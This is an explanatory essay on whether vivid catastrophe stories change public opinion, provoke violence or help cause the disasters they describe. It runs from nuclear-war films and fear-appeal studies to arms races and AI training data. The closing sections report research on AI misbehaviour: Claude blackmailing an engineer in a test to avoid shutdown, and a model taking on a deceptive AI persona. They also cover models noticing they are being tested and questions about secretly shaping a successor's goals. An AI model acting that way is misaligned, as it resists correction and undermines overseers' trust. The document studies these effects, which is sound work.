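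Critics who refuse to describe any route to disaster create the opposite imbalance. The doctors with the short list gave appendicitis too little weight because nobody had mentioned it, rather than because they had judged it unlikely. People who ask how a computer program could possibly kill everyone are in a similar position until somebody answers, so their doubt before then is weak evidence about the risk.

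Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people forecast the future of AI, read a scenario as long as *AI 2027*, and then forecast again. The small shifts in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's headline experiments and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggest that the effect would be modest. But the headlines contained no narrative, and the tournament's forecasters had already thought hard about the question. A long scenario probably has the most effect on readers with no prior opinion. An experiment would need to recruit such readers and question them again some weeks later, when they had forgotten most of the details.

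## Whether vivid accounts move the public to act or to turn away

In February 1982 *The New Yorker* published three essays by the journalist Jonathan Schell, which became the book *The Fate of the Earth*. Like Herman Kahn, Schell asked readers to imagine a nuclear war in detail. Kahn had argued that a well-prepared country could recover, but Schell described what a full-scale attack would do to New York and to the natural world, and argued that it might leave nobody alive. He also asked readers to think about the people who would then never be born.

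Schell wrote that it would be wrong to call extinction certain and equally wrong to rule it out. The social scientist Brian Martin complained that Schell nonetheless introduced worst cases as possibilities and later treated them as certainties.

Schell's book became a key text for campaigners who wanted both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, and in June hundreds of thousands marched for one in New York. But Schell was writing for a public that was already frightened. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Several large churches had also backed a freeze by then. Officials added to the fear by trying to reassure people. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that Americans could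 survive in holes covered with doors and earth, and that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". In a master's thesis, Powell found that the expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and then declined. Schell may have given frightened people better arguments, but we can't separate his influence from that of everything else that was frightening them.

### A hundred million viewers

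On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it, in 46 per cent of American homes with a television and 62 per cent of those with a set switched on. The characters are farmers, doctors and students, none of whom expresses a political opinion. After the attack, officials advise the farmers to scrape several inches of contaminated soil off their fields before planting, as Kahn might have done, and the farmers scoff.

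Supporters and opponents of the film both expected it to have a powerful effect. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and a group of anti-nuclear doctors cleared their schedules for the next day.

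The hotlines for distressed viewers stayed largely quiet. ABC reported about 1,000 telephone calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most of the callers supported the film. The White House received enough calls to keep its operators counting for a day. Researchers who questioned people before and after the film found a mixture of changes:

| What researchers asked about | After the film | Source |
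|---|---|---|
| Views on defence, armaments and nuclear war | Little change | Crossen and colleagues |
| Support for President Reagan | Rose | Crossen and colleagues |
| Belief that one's own actions could help prevent a war | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Expected chance of surviving a war, and wish to survive one | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to take part in anti-nuclear activities | Rose | Schofield and Pavelchak |

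The first two results come from *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), which surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. The researchers also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The other three results come from *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), which surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards.

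The two studies are compatible, because somebody can become more afraid of a war without changing their mind about how to prevent one. More surprisingly, Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt gloomier and more helpless, yet were more likely to say they would do something. But it is easy to report an intention, and their survey could not show how many people later went to a meeting. Most of those affected by the film may have resolved to act while doubting that they could.

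Many of the changes appeared both in people who had watched the film and in people who had not. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the weeks of publicity, but the overlap also makes it harder to tell what caused the changes. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, which gave anyone interviewed after that date another reason to feel gloomy.

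People who already had firm opinions interpreted the film to suit them. A television news programme followed the Bartons, who supported a freeze, and the Levys, who supported deterrence. Both families thought the film argued against deterrence. The Bartons considered it a slap in the face to complacent people, while Helene Levy thought it was psychological warfare to make Americans disarm.

### Who told viewers what to do next

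The makers of *The Day After* kept policy out of the script and called the film a public service announcement. ABC refused to show an advertisement for an anti-nuclear telephone line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards, so campaigners had to reach viewers through viewing parties, candlelit vigils and interviews on local stations. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film did not address how to prevent a war.

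Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called the film "very effective", wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and added that "we're going to take it over". Straight after the broadcast, his secretary of state, George Shultz, told ABC viewers that the film showed why the government had to continue its existing policy.

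Shultz called the film a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. Overpeck reports that a poll cited in *Time* found more support for Reagan's nuclear policy after the film, and fewer people expecting a war. Shultz's reassurance may explain why viewers rallied to the president. They had just watched something terrifying, and he offered a way to feel safer that required no effort, while campaigners were asking them to give up their evenings. However, no study randomly assigned some viewers to miss Shultz's remarks, so his effect on opinion remains a guess.

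Historians disagree about how the film affected Reagan. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the events of that autumn, including the film, with "a stark reversal in Reagan’s rhetoric and policy". Overpeck saw no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, since Reagan kept placing missiles in Europe.

### Fear appeals

Health campaigners have argued for decades over whether frightening people helps. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In *Appealing to fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of experiments on such messages from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. It was then the largest analysis of its kind.

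The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29 standard deviations. Suppose people who had not seen a message scored 50 on average on a scale of willingness to be vaccinated, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) of 20 points. People who had seen the message would average about 56. The difference is real but small, and many people who had not seen the message would still be more willing than many who had.

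Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, went further in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), saying there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired. That is evidence against the common claim that frightened people usually turn away. But most of the experiments concerned health, where the threat is to the reader and a doctor can usually offer a remedy. Readers can do much less about nuclear war.

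In her dissertation, Tannenbaum (2015) reported that fear appeals worked better when they included statements about efficacy, meaning that the recommended action would work and that the audience could carry it out, and when they asked people to act once rather than repeatedly. Vaccination meets these conditions well, but joining a disarmament campaign meets them poorly because the work goes on for years and nobody can be sure that it will succeed.

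People's belief that they can act may matter differently from their belief that acting will help. In later work on fear appeals, telling people that they were able to act did not change the size of the effect. This makes sense if people already know that they can write to a politician and doubt only that it would do any good. For nuclear war and AI, that doubt is much harder to remove than doubt about being able to act.

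Other researchers think that fear appeals rarely work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises the dispute, in which opponents argue that such messages trigger defensive reactions and supporters cite better attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They disagree partly because researchers measure different things. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured what people did afterwards. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

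### Vivid and plain versions of the same message

A message such as "Nuclear war would kill most Americans" can be frightening without being vivid, because it contains nothing a reader can picture. Psychologists usually call information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the reader in place or time. By that definition, Kahn's detailed table of deaths and recovery times is hardly vivid, but the farmers in *The Day After* are, even though the film gives few figures.

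*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. Some compared a photograph with a scientific diagram, and others a personal story with statistics. Vividness improved attitudes towards the message's recommendation by 0.31 standard deviations, and intentions by 0.39.

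These averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that found no significant effect and did not report their averages, and when a study had more than two levels of vividness, they compared only the highest and the lowest. The results also varied a great deal. In three of their own four experiments, vividness had a fairly large positive effect, but in the fourth it had none. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who heard an editorial with concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the images distracted them from the argument.

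They found that the effect of vividness varied with how much people remembered and how much they thought about the message. Someone who reads *AI 2027* in an afternoon and discusses it with friends may therefore react differently from someone who sees its most lurid paragraph quoted in a newspaper.

Blondé and Girandola also describe an experiment in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, although it had not changed their own attitudes. Writers of scenarios could be misled by this effect, because they hear mostly from readers who found the story gripping. A reader who tells them that a scenario is terrifying and will surely convince other people may not have been convinced.

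### "Doom and gloom" in 63 countries

Hardly any of this research looked at action that required effort or sacrifice. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is a large exception. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises about climate change, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the eleven used what the researchers called "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

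Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers from a screen. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

The negative messages increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, far more than any other approach, and also increased it among people who doubted climate change. But people who read the messages planted fewer trees than the control group, and readers with low or moderate belief in climate change became less supportive of climate policies.

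Frightening messages may have reduced tree planting by making a few trees seem futile. Or participants may have been short of time and wanted to finish the online survey, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues tried to adjust for the time the exercises took, five of the other approaches increased tree planting, but the negative messages still did not. Half of all participants completed the full eight pages, which limited how much any message could increase the total.

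The result on policy support is more worrying for campaigners, because those questions took only a few seconds to answer, so lack of time doesn't explain the result well. A frightening message may strike skeptical people as manipulative, as *The Day After* struck the Levys. If so, making a scenario more frightening could win more attention but lose support among the people who most need persuading.

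A gentler approach raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants wrote a letter to a child they knew, to be read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. This worked on nearly everyone except the firmest sceptics. Schell had also asked his readers to think about future generations, but he had them imagine children who would never exist, while the letter-writers imagined a child who would grow up and had to think of something they were doing to help.

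A message about personal responsibility can fail too. Many environmental organisations offer calculators that show people their carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that this feedback did not change behaviour. It can worry people without persuading them that anything they could do would matter.

### Frightening people about AI

People respond to frightening messages most readily when they already half agree, when the message asks for something specific and easy, and when they think doing it will work. Someone who shares a post meets all three conditions. A reader of *AI 2027* is less likely to respond, because a committee of ten makes the important decisions in the story while ordinary citizens mostly watch. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international ban, but readers have to believe both that governments would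 agree to one and that their own letters could help bring it about.

In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, harms such as job losses worried people more than extinction did, which fits this pattern. Voters know what it means to ask for protection at work or limits on chatbots for children, since governments have regulated employers and products before. But the messages differed in several ways at once, so extinction may have done badly because people found it unlikely rather than because they felt helpless.

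In Pew Research Center polls about the growing use of AI in daily life, 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2022. The figure rose to 52 per cent in 2023, then stood at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025, two months after the scenario *AI 2027* appeared. The 2023 rise followed the release of ChatGPT and the first widely reported extinction warnings, and we can't tell from the polls which of them frightened people. The lack of a rise in 2025 suggests that *AI 2027* had not yet changed opinion in the country as a whole, whatever its effect on officials and technologists. But people can worry about extinction and still enjoy using AI every day, so a question about daily life may miss a rise in that worry.

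The effect of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 is even harder to measure. The attack on Hugging Face was recent news, and the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown within weeks, so any of the three could have caused a rise in public concern that autumn. Pollsters would need to have questioned the same people before 8 September and again soon after, as Schofield and Pavelchak did with the film. Comparing people who saw Coxon's posts with people who did not would be unreliable, because his claim also reached millions through news reports and friends, just as the 1983 controversy over *The Day After* affected people who never watched it.

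Researchers could settle more with an experiment that gives some people a vivid story about AI and others a plain statement of the same argument. Half of each group would also receive a specific request, such as to call a named politician in support of a particular bill, with the telephone number. The researchers would then count the calls, which is a better measure than asking people whether they intend to call. If the vivid story increased calls only when it came with the request, campaigners would know that the story motivated people but that they also needed to be told what to do. If it reduced calls even with the request, campaigners would have better evidence of avoidance than the climate study provides.

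### Threats against people who build AI

Critics have also said that people who predict extinction encourage violence. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop large AI training runs everywhere and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted states to enforce an international agreement, by force as a last resort, and that attacks by individuals would not stop anybody from building AI.

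His answer is consistent, since every law ultimately depends on force. But a writer can't control what each reader concludes. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a reported threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had renounced its commitment to nonviolence.

One case cannot show that warnings of extinction cause violence, because a person who threatens strangers may have many troubles and might have fixed on another issue. The experiments on fear appeals cannot rule out such an effect either. If a message drove one reader in a million to violence, a study of 27,000 people would have a 97 per cent chance of including nobody who reacted that way. Albarracín's statement that fear appeals do not backfire concerns average attitudes and behaviour, not reactions this rare.

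A stronger form of the accusation doesn't depend on any particular incident. If a person really believes that a few hundred engineers are about to kill everyone, the ordinary reasons against hurting them may start to look weak. Writers who hold that belief can reply that, by their own account of the problem, violence would fail. Several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI, so frightening the staff of one would not stop the others, and it would turn the public against the agreement between governments that Yudkowsky wants. They can also fairly say that if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would lead to far more deaths than speaking.

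That reply justifies publishing the warning, but not every way of writing it. Fear-appeal research suggests that what frightened readers do depends partly on whether they can see a workable step to take. An author who describes the danger and names the people responsible, but offers readers nothing lawful to do about it, leaves them in the worst position. That author is more open to the charge than one who ends by suggesting that readers support a treaty or write to a politician about a bill.

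## Whether stories of catastrophe help to bring it about

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money at once. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that causes the event it predicts because people act on it. Critics have suspected that catastrophe scenarios can help cause catastrophes in the same way. Leaders who read that their country could survive a nuclear war might become readier to fight one, and governments that read about a rival's lead might start a race they would otherwise have avoided. Since 2025 some researchers have also worried that AI systems pick up bad behaviour from human stories about bad AI systems.

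### How shelters could cost lives

Suppose a country faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 80 million of its people. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. The government then builds shelters that would halve the deaths in a war, but its leaders become bolder and the yearly chance of war triples to 3 per cent. The expected toll rises to 1.2 million a year. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how shelters that would save lives in any war can still raise the expected number of deaths.

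If preparations multiply the chance of war by *k* and reduce the deaths in a war to a fraction *d* of what they would have been, they save lives on average when *k* × *d* is less than 1. Preparations that halve the deaths are therefore worthwhile as long as they less than double the chance of war. If Herman Kahn was right that shelters would cut American deaths from thirty million to ten million, they would have had to more than triple the chance of war to do harm, so his critics needed to show that shelters would make leaders much more likely to go to war.

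Counting foreign deaths weakens the case for shelters. If the hypothetical war also killed 80 million people in other countries, American shelters would reduce the total only from 160 million to 120 million, and a rise of more than a third in the chance of war would outweigh the benefit. Kahn saw that other people had a stake. In a passage Wohlstetter reproduces, he wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

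Kahn thought shelters would make war less likely, which would put *k* below 1, but nobody has measured *k*. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, but officials mostly marked and stocked the basements of existing buildings, and interest faded within a few years. Switzerland later built shelter places for its whole population and became no more warlike, but it had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union is a better test because it had nuclear weapons and spent much more on civil defence than the United States. Some Americans in the 1970s took this spending as a sign that it was preparing to fight, but the CIA concluded in 1978 that the existing Soviet defences would not encourage Soviet leaders to run a greater risk of nuclear attack.

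War plans might also tempt leaders into war, especially if they make it sound bearable. According to New Left Review, Kahn's second book described wars in which the two sides took turns destroying one city at a time until one of them called a halt, and argued that such a war might kill fewer people than the Second World War. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen of the White House staff and Henry Rowen, a former RAND analyst, planned a surprise attack on Soviet bomber and missile bases that they thought might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. Critics of the strategists feared this kind of plan, but Kennedy did not use it, and the Berlin crisis ended without a war.

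That case is reassuring, but it can't show that such plans had no effect. If planning had doubled the yearly chance of war from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of the 45 years of peace that Schelling marvelled at would still have been 40 per cent, down from 64 per cent.

### The advantage of firing first

Planning can also cause a war by frightening the other side. Kahn's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" is a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when it would start a war.

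Suppose a government would lose 100 million people if the enemy struck first, but only 30 million if it struck first, because it would destroy many enemy missiles on the ground. If the chance that the enemy is about to strike is *q*, the expected death toll is *q* × 100 million from waiting and a certain 30 million from striking. A government that cared only about its own dead would strike once *q* passed 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's alarm raises the other's estimate of the chance of attack.

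Protecting the weapons, as Kahn proposed, raises the value of *q* at which the government would strike first. If a first strike could destroy hardly any of the enemy's missiles, the government might lose 90 million people even when it struck first, and *q* would have to pass 90 per cent. Shelters lower the threshold in this example. If they saved 20 million lives either way, the government would lose 80 million people if the enemy struck first and 10 million if it struck first itself, so it would strike once *q* passed 12.5 per cent. Kahn wanted both, but in a crisis only protecting the weapons clearly makes it safer to wait.

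According to Wohlstetter, he warned that a force that looked "trigger-happy" was the easiest way to put unintended strain on an enemy, and that an anxious government might decide "better a fearful end than an endless fear".

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been real. Some historians who have read the Warsaw Pact's records doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Even so, the alert shows that one side's rehearsal can change what the other side's forces do.

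### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a bomb to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 2,000 long-range missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

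The American programme went ahead anyway, and the country ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary throughout, said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. Fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist had helped to produce an arms race. The Soviet Union, which had tried to make up for its weakness by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, then built its own force and overtook the United States in long-range land missiles by about 1970.

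The strategists were only partly to blame. President Eisenhower's government had begun the main missile programmes before Alsop wrote his column, the armed services wanted them, and Khrushchev himself encouraged the false belief in the gap. Some of the money also bought the kind of safety Kahn had recommended, since a submarine that nobody can find gives its owner no reason to fire in a hurry. Kahn's scenario of Soviet blackmail was conditional on the gap turning out to be real, but a reader would have remembered the undefended bombers better than that condition.

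### The race to build AI

Stories of a race to build AI could work in the same way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both a real race and talking as if there were one, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A *Foreign Affairs* article, summarized by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), went further. It argued that the danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to release unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind. The article also dismissed fears of a robot uprising, so people can accept this argument without believing in AI doom.

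How much the story matters depends on what each country wants. If the United States and China would each rather win than have both go slowly, each will race regardless of what it believes about the other, so writers aren't the cause. If both would prefer to go slowly and each races only because it fears the other won't, the outcome depends on what they believe about each other, which stories can influence.

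Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the fullest case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI that could do the work of an expert was plausible by 2027 and that the Chinese government would soon realise its importance. He therefore argued that the United States should build enormous computing and power capacity and guard its research against spies. He also worried about losing control of AI, and thought a country with a comfortable lead could afford to spend some of it on safety. That is a good reason to want a lead, but only one country can have it, and the other has to hurry. In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind, and a version of the same problem drives the plot.

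Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions whether China was racing. China's main national plan for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore" ways to develop it. The government has not gathered computing power into one large project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their resources may be limited, since Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese state may also have secret plans, as the Soviet Union did.

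The article also reports some evidence that the American story changes what happens in China. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes how talk of a race would help to cause one.

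Companies have also stood to gain from the story. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chips and data centres. He would profit from the spending he recommended, though he may simply have invested according to his beliefs.

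Some experts think hurrying to build AGI could be safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If they come from that period, shortening it might be better. But a government could know this only if it knew what would happen once AGI arrived.

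*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear war. It argues that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the worst moments of the arms race, and that AI is more like a nuclear winter, which spreads slowly through connected systems. This criticism applies better to claims that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else than to warnings that nobody will control it, because there is no reason to race if the winner also dies.

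### Founding companies out of fear

Some people who warned about superintelligence may have helped create the companies now trying to build it. Shane Legg took the danger of extinction seriously before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel around the time of a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace later left to found Anthropic.

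Altman posted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The LessWrong discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists that post alongside *Situational Awareness*. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history broadly supports his claim.

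It is harder to say how much later AGI would have come without the warnings. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 to translate text, and their work did not depend on fears of catastrophe. Microsoft's $13 billion was more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. But money for AGI was scarce in 2010, when few respectable investors would discuss it, and Google was cautious about releasing chatbots until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The warnings probably brought the race forward by some years. Whether that made extinction more likely depends on whether companies founded by worried people are safer than those that would have taken their place, which Anthropic's staff and Jacob Coxon still argue about.

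### A telephone line between rivals

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. China called the talks an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two countries were discussing machines that could outwit humanity. The two governments set the next exchange for November.

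This is evidence against the simple version of the race story, because governments that thought only about winning would have little reason to talk. Xi Jinping said during the visit that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But the agreement does not limit what either country builds. Weeks earlier, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that they could stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

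A channel could still prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might see a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick explanation would make them think an attack less likely, much as protected missiles do in Kahn's scenario. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to pass on.

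The nuclear precedent suggests only modest hopes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents, but both countries kept building missiles. Both agreements followed real scares, as the AI channel followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to credit any written scenario with creating that channel.

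### What AI systems learn from stories about AI

Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about murderous computers. In March 2025 Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who posts as TurnTrout (2025), warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model that learns to predict essays saying that powerful AIs will probably have bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. When somebody later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it draws on what it has read about how AIs behave.

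Turner noticed that much of the misbehaviour researchers had found closely matched what earlier writers had predicted. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said that the writers might have been right, that researchers might find only what they look for, or that the writing might have caused the behaviour. He still called the idea "pretty hypothetical". The last explanation seems to fit one case. Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included transcripts the researchers had published.

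*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment on the question. The researchers trained four small language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out text about AI in general and unflattering accounts of other intelligent non-humans, about 9 per cent of the total. For the other two, they added to the ordinary text about 5.5 billion tokens of research papers, news reports, science fiction and other documents that AI models had written for the purpose. These documents showed AIs in difficult situations, doing the wrong thing in one set and the right thing in the other.

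The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with one good and one bad answer. They based one question on a passage in *AI 2027* and asked the model to design its successor, either to share its developers' goals or secretly to share its own. The added documents dealt with the situations in 2,671 questions but not with those in the other 1,503. The models chose the bad answer this often:

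| What the model read about AI | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped, so something in what people write about AI seems to make models answer worse. But the filter removed product reviews and robot films along with warnings of extinction, and nobody knows which of these made the answers worse. Adding bad examples raised the rate of bad answers by only six points, and had no effect in situations the added documents had not covered. A model choosing at random would give the bad answer half the time, so the 51 per cent rate may reflect confusion more than a preference for bad answers.

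Companies also put models through post-training, a later stage that teaches them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs gave fewer bad answers than the one trained on ordinary text. The harm lasted in some other versions, in which the researchers added the bad examples late in training. The benefit of examples of well-behaved AIs also lasted. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these good examples gave bad answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on good examples did slightly worse on tests of general ability.

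These models were far weaker than commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind. The questions also tested which of two written options a model picks, and that may differ from what it would do with access to a company's computers.

A 75,000-word book comes to roughly 100,000 tokens, so the researchers needed the equivalent of about 55,000 books to get that six-point rise. Publishing one more gloomy book would make no measurable difference, but publishing a description of a particular test or trick may matter more. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was being tested over 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous version. The difference probably came from material the newer model had seen in training.

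Anthropic later found signs of the same effect in its own products. In 2025 it had reported that Claude, placed in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's safety training had not covered such situations, and that Claude had fallen back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction and other text. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test was not called Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail, improved its behaviour. In one experiment, such stories combined with documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

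Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own product's behavior. The accusation has some force, but by the researchers' account, much of the fault lies with the company, which chose the text and left the gap in the training. Their account also suggests a remedy that doesn't require writers to hold back. Turner recommended changing how companies train AI and, at Daniel Kokotajlo's request, added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* have also suggested giving models a million stories about AIs that behave well.

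Another commenter under Turner's post doubted that good stories would help for long, because a more intelligent system would work out the advantages of deception by itself. This is the coffee-robot argument, and if it is right, both gloomy and cheerful stories matter less as AI improves.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can also help to prevent what it predicts. Merton's example was Karl Marx, whose prediction that workers would grow ever poorer encouraged them to organise, and trade unions then helped to prove him wrong. Kahn hoped for something similar when he dedicated *On Thermonuclear War* "to the goal of anticipating, alleviating and avoiding crises", and he would have counted a century without the catastrophe he feared as a success.

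A warning that prevents a disaster looks the same as a false alarm. In the late 1990s engineers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that little went wrong in Italy either, though it had done much less. The repairers could reply that Italy relied less on old computers and benefited from software that other countries had paid to fix. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but not that all of it was.

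The warning about the ozone layer is easier to judge. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to restrict the gases. Scientists can measure the gases and the ozone, and have calculated that without the treaty about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065, but nobody can do a similar calculation for nuclear war or superintelligence.

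A commenter under Turner's post applied the idea to stories about AI. If training on ordinary human writing can't make an AI dangerous, stories about bad AIs did no harm. If it can, companies need to know about the danger, so someone has to write about it. Silence would have been better only if ordinary writing were safe and stories about bad AIs were the sole problem. Even then, silence was no longer possible, because the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had told such a story decades earlier.

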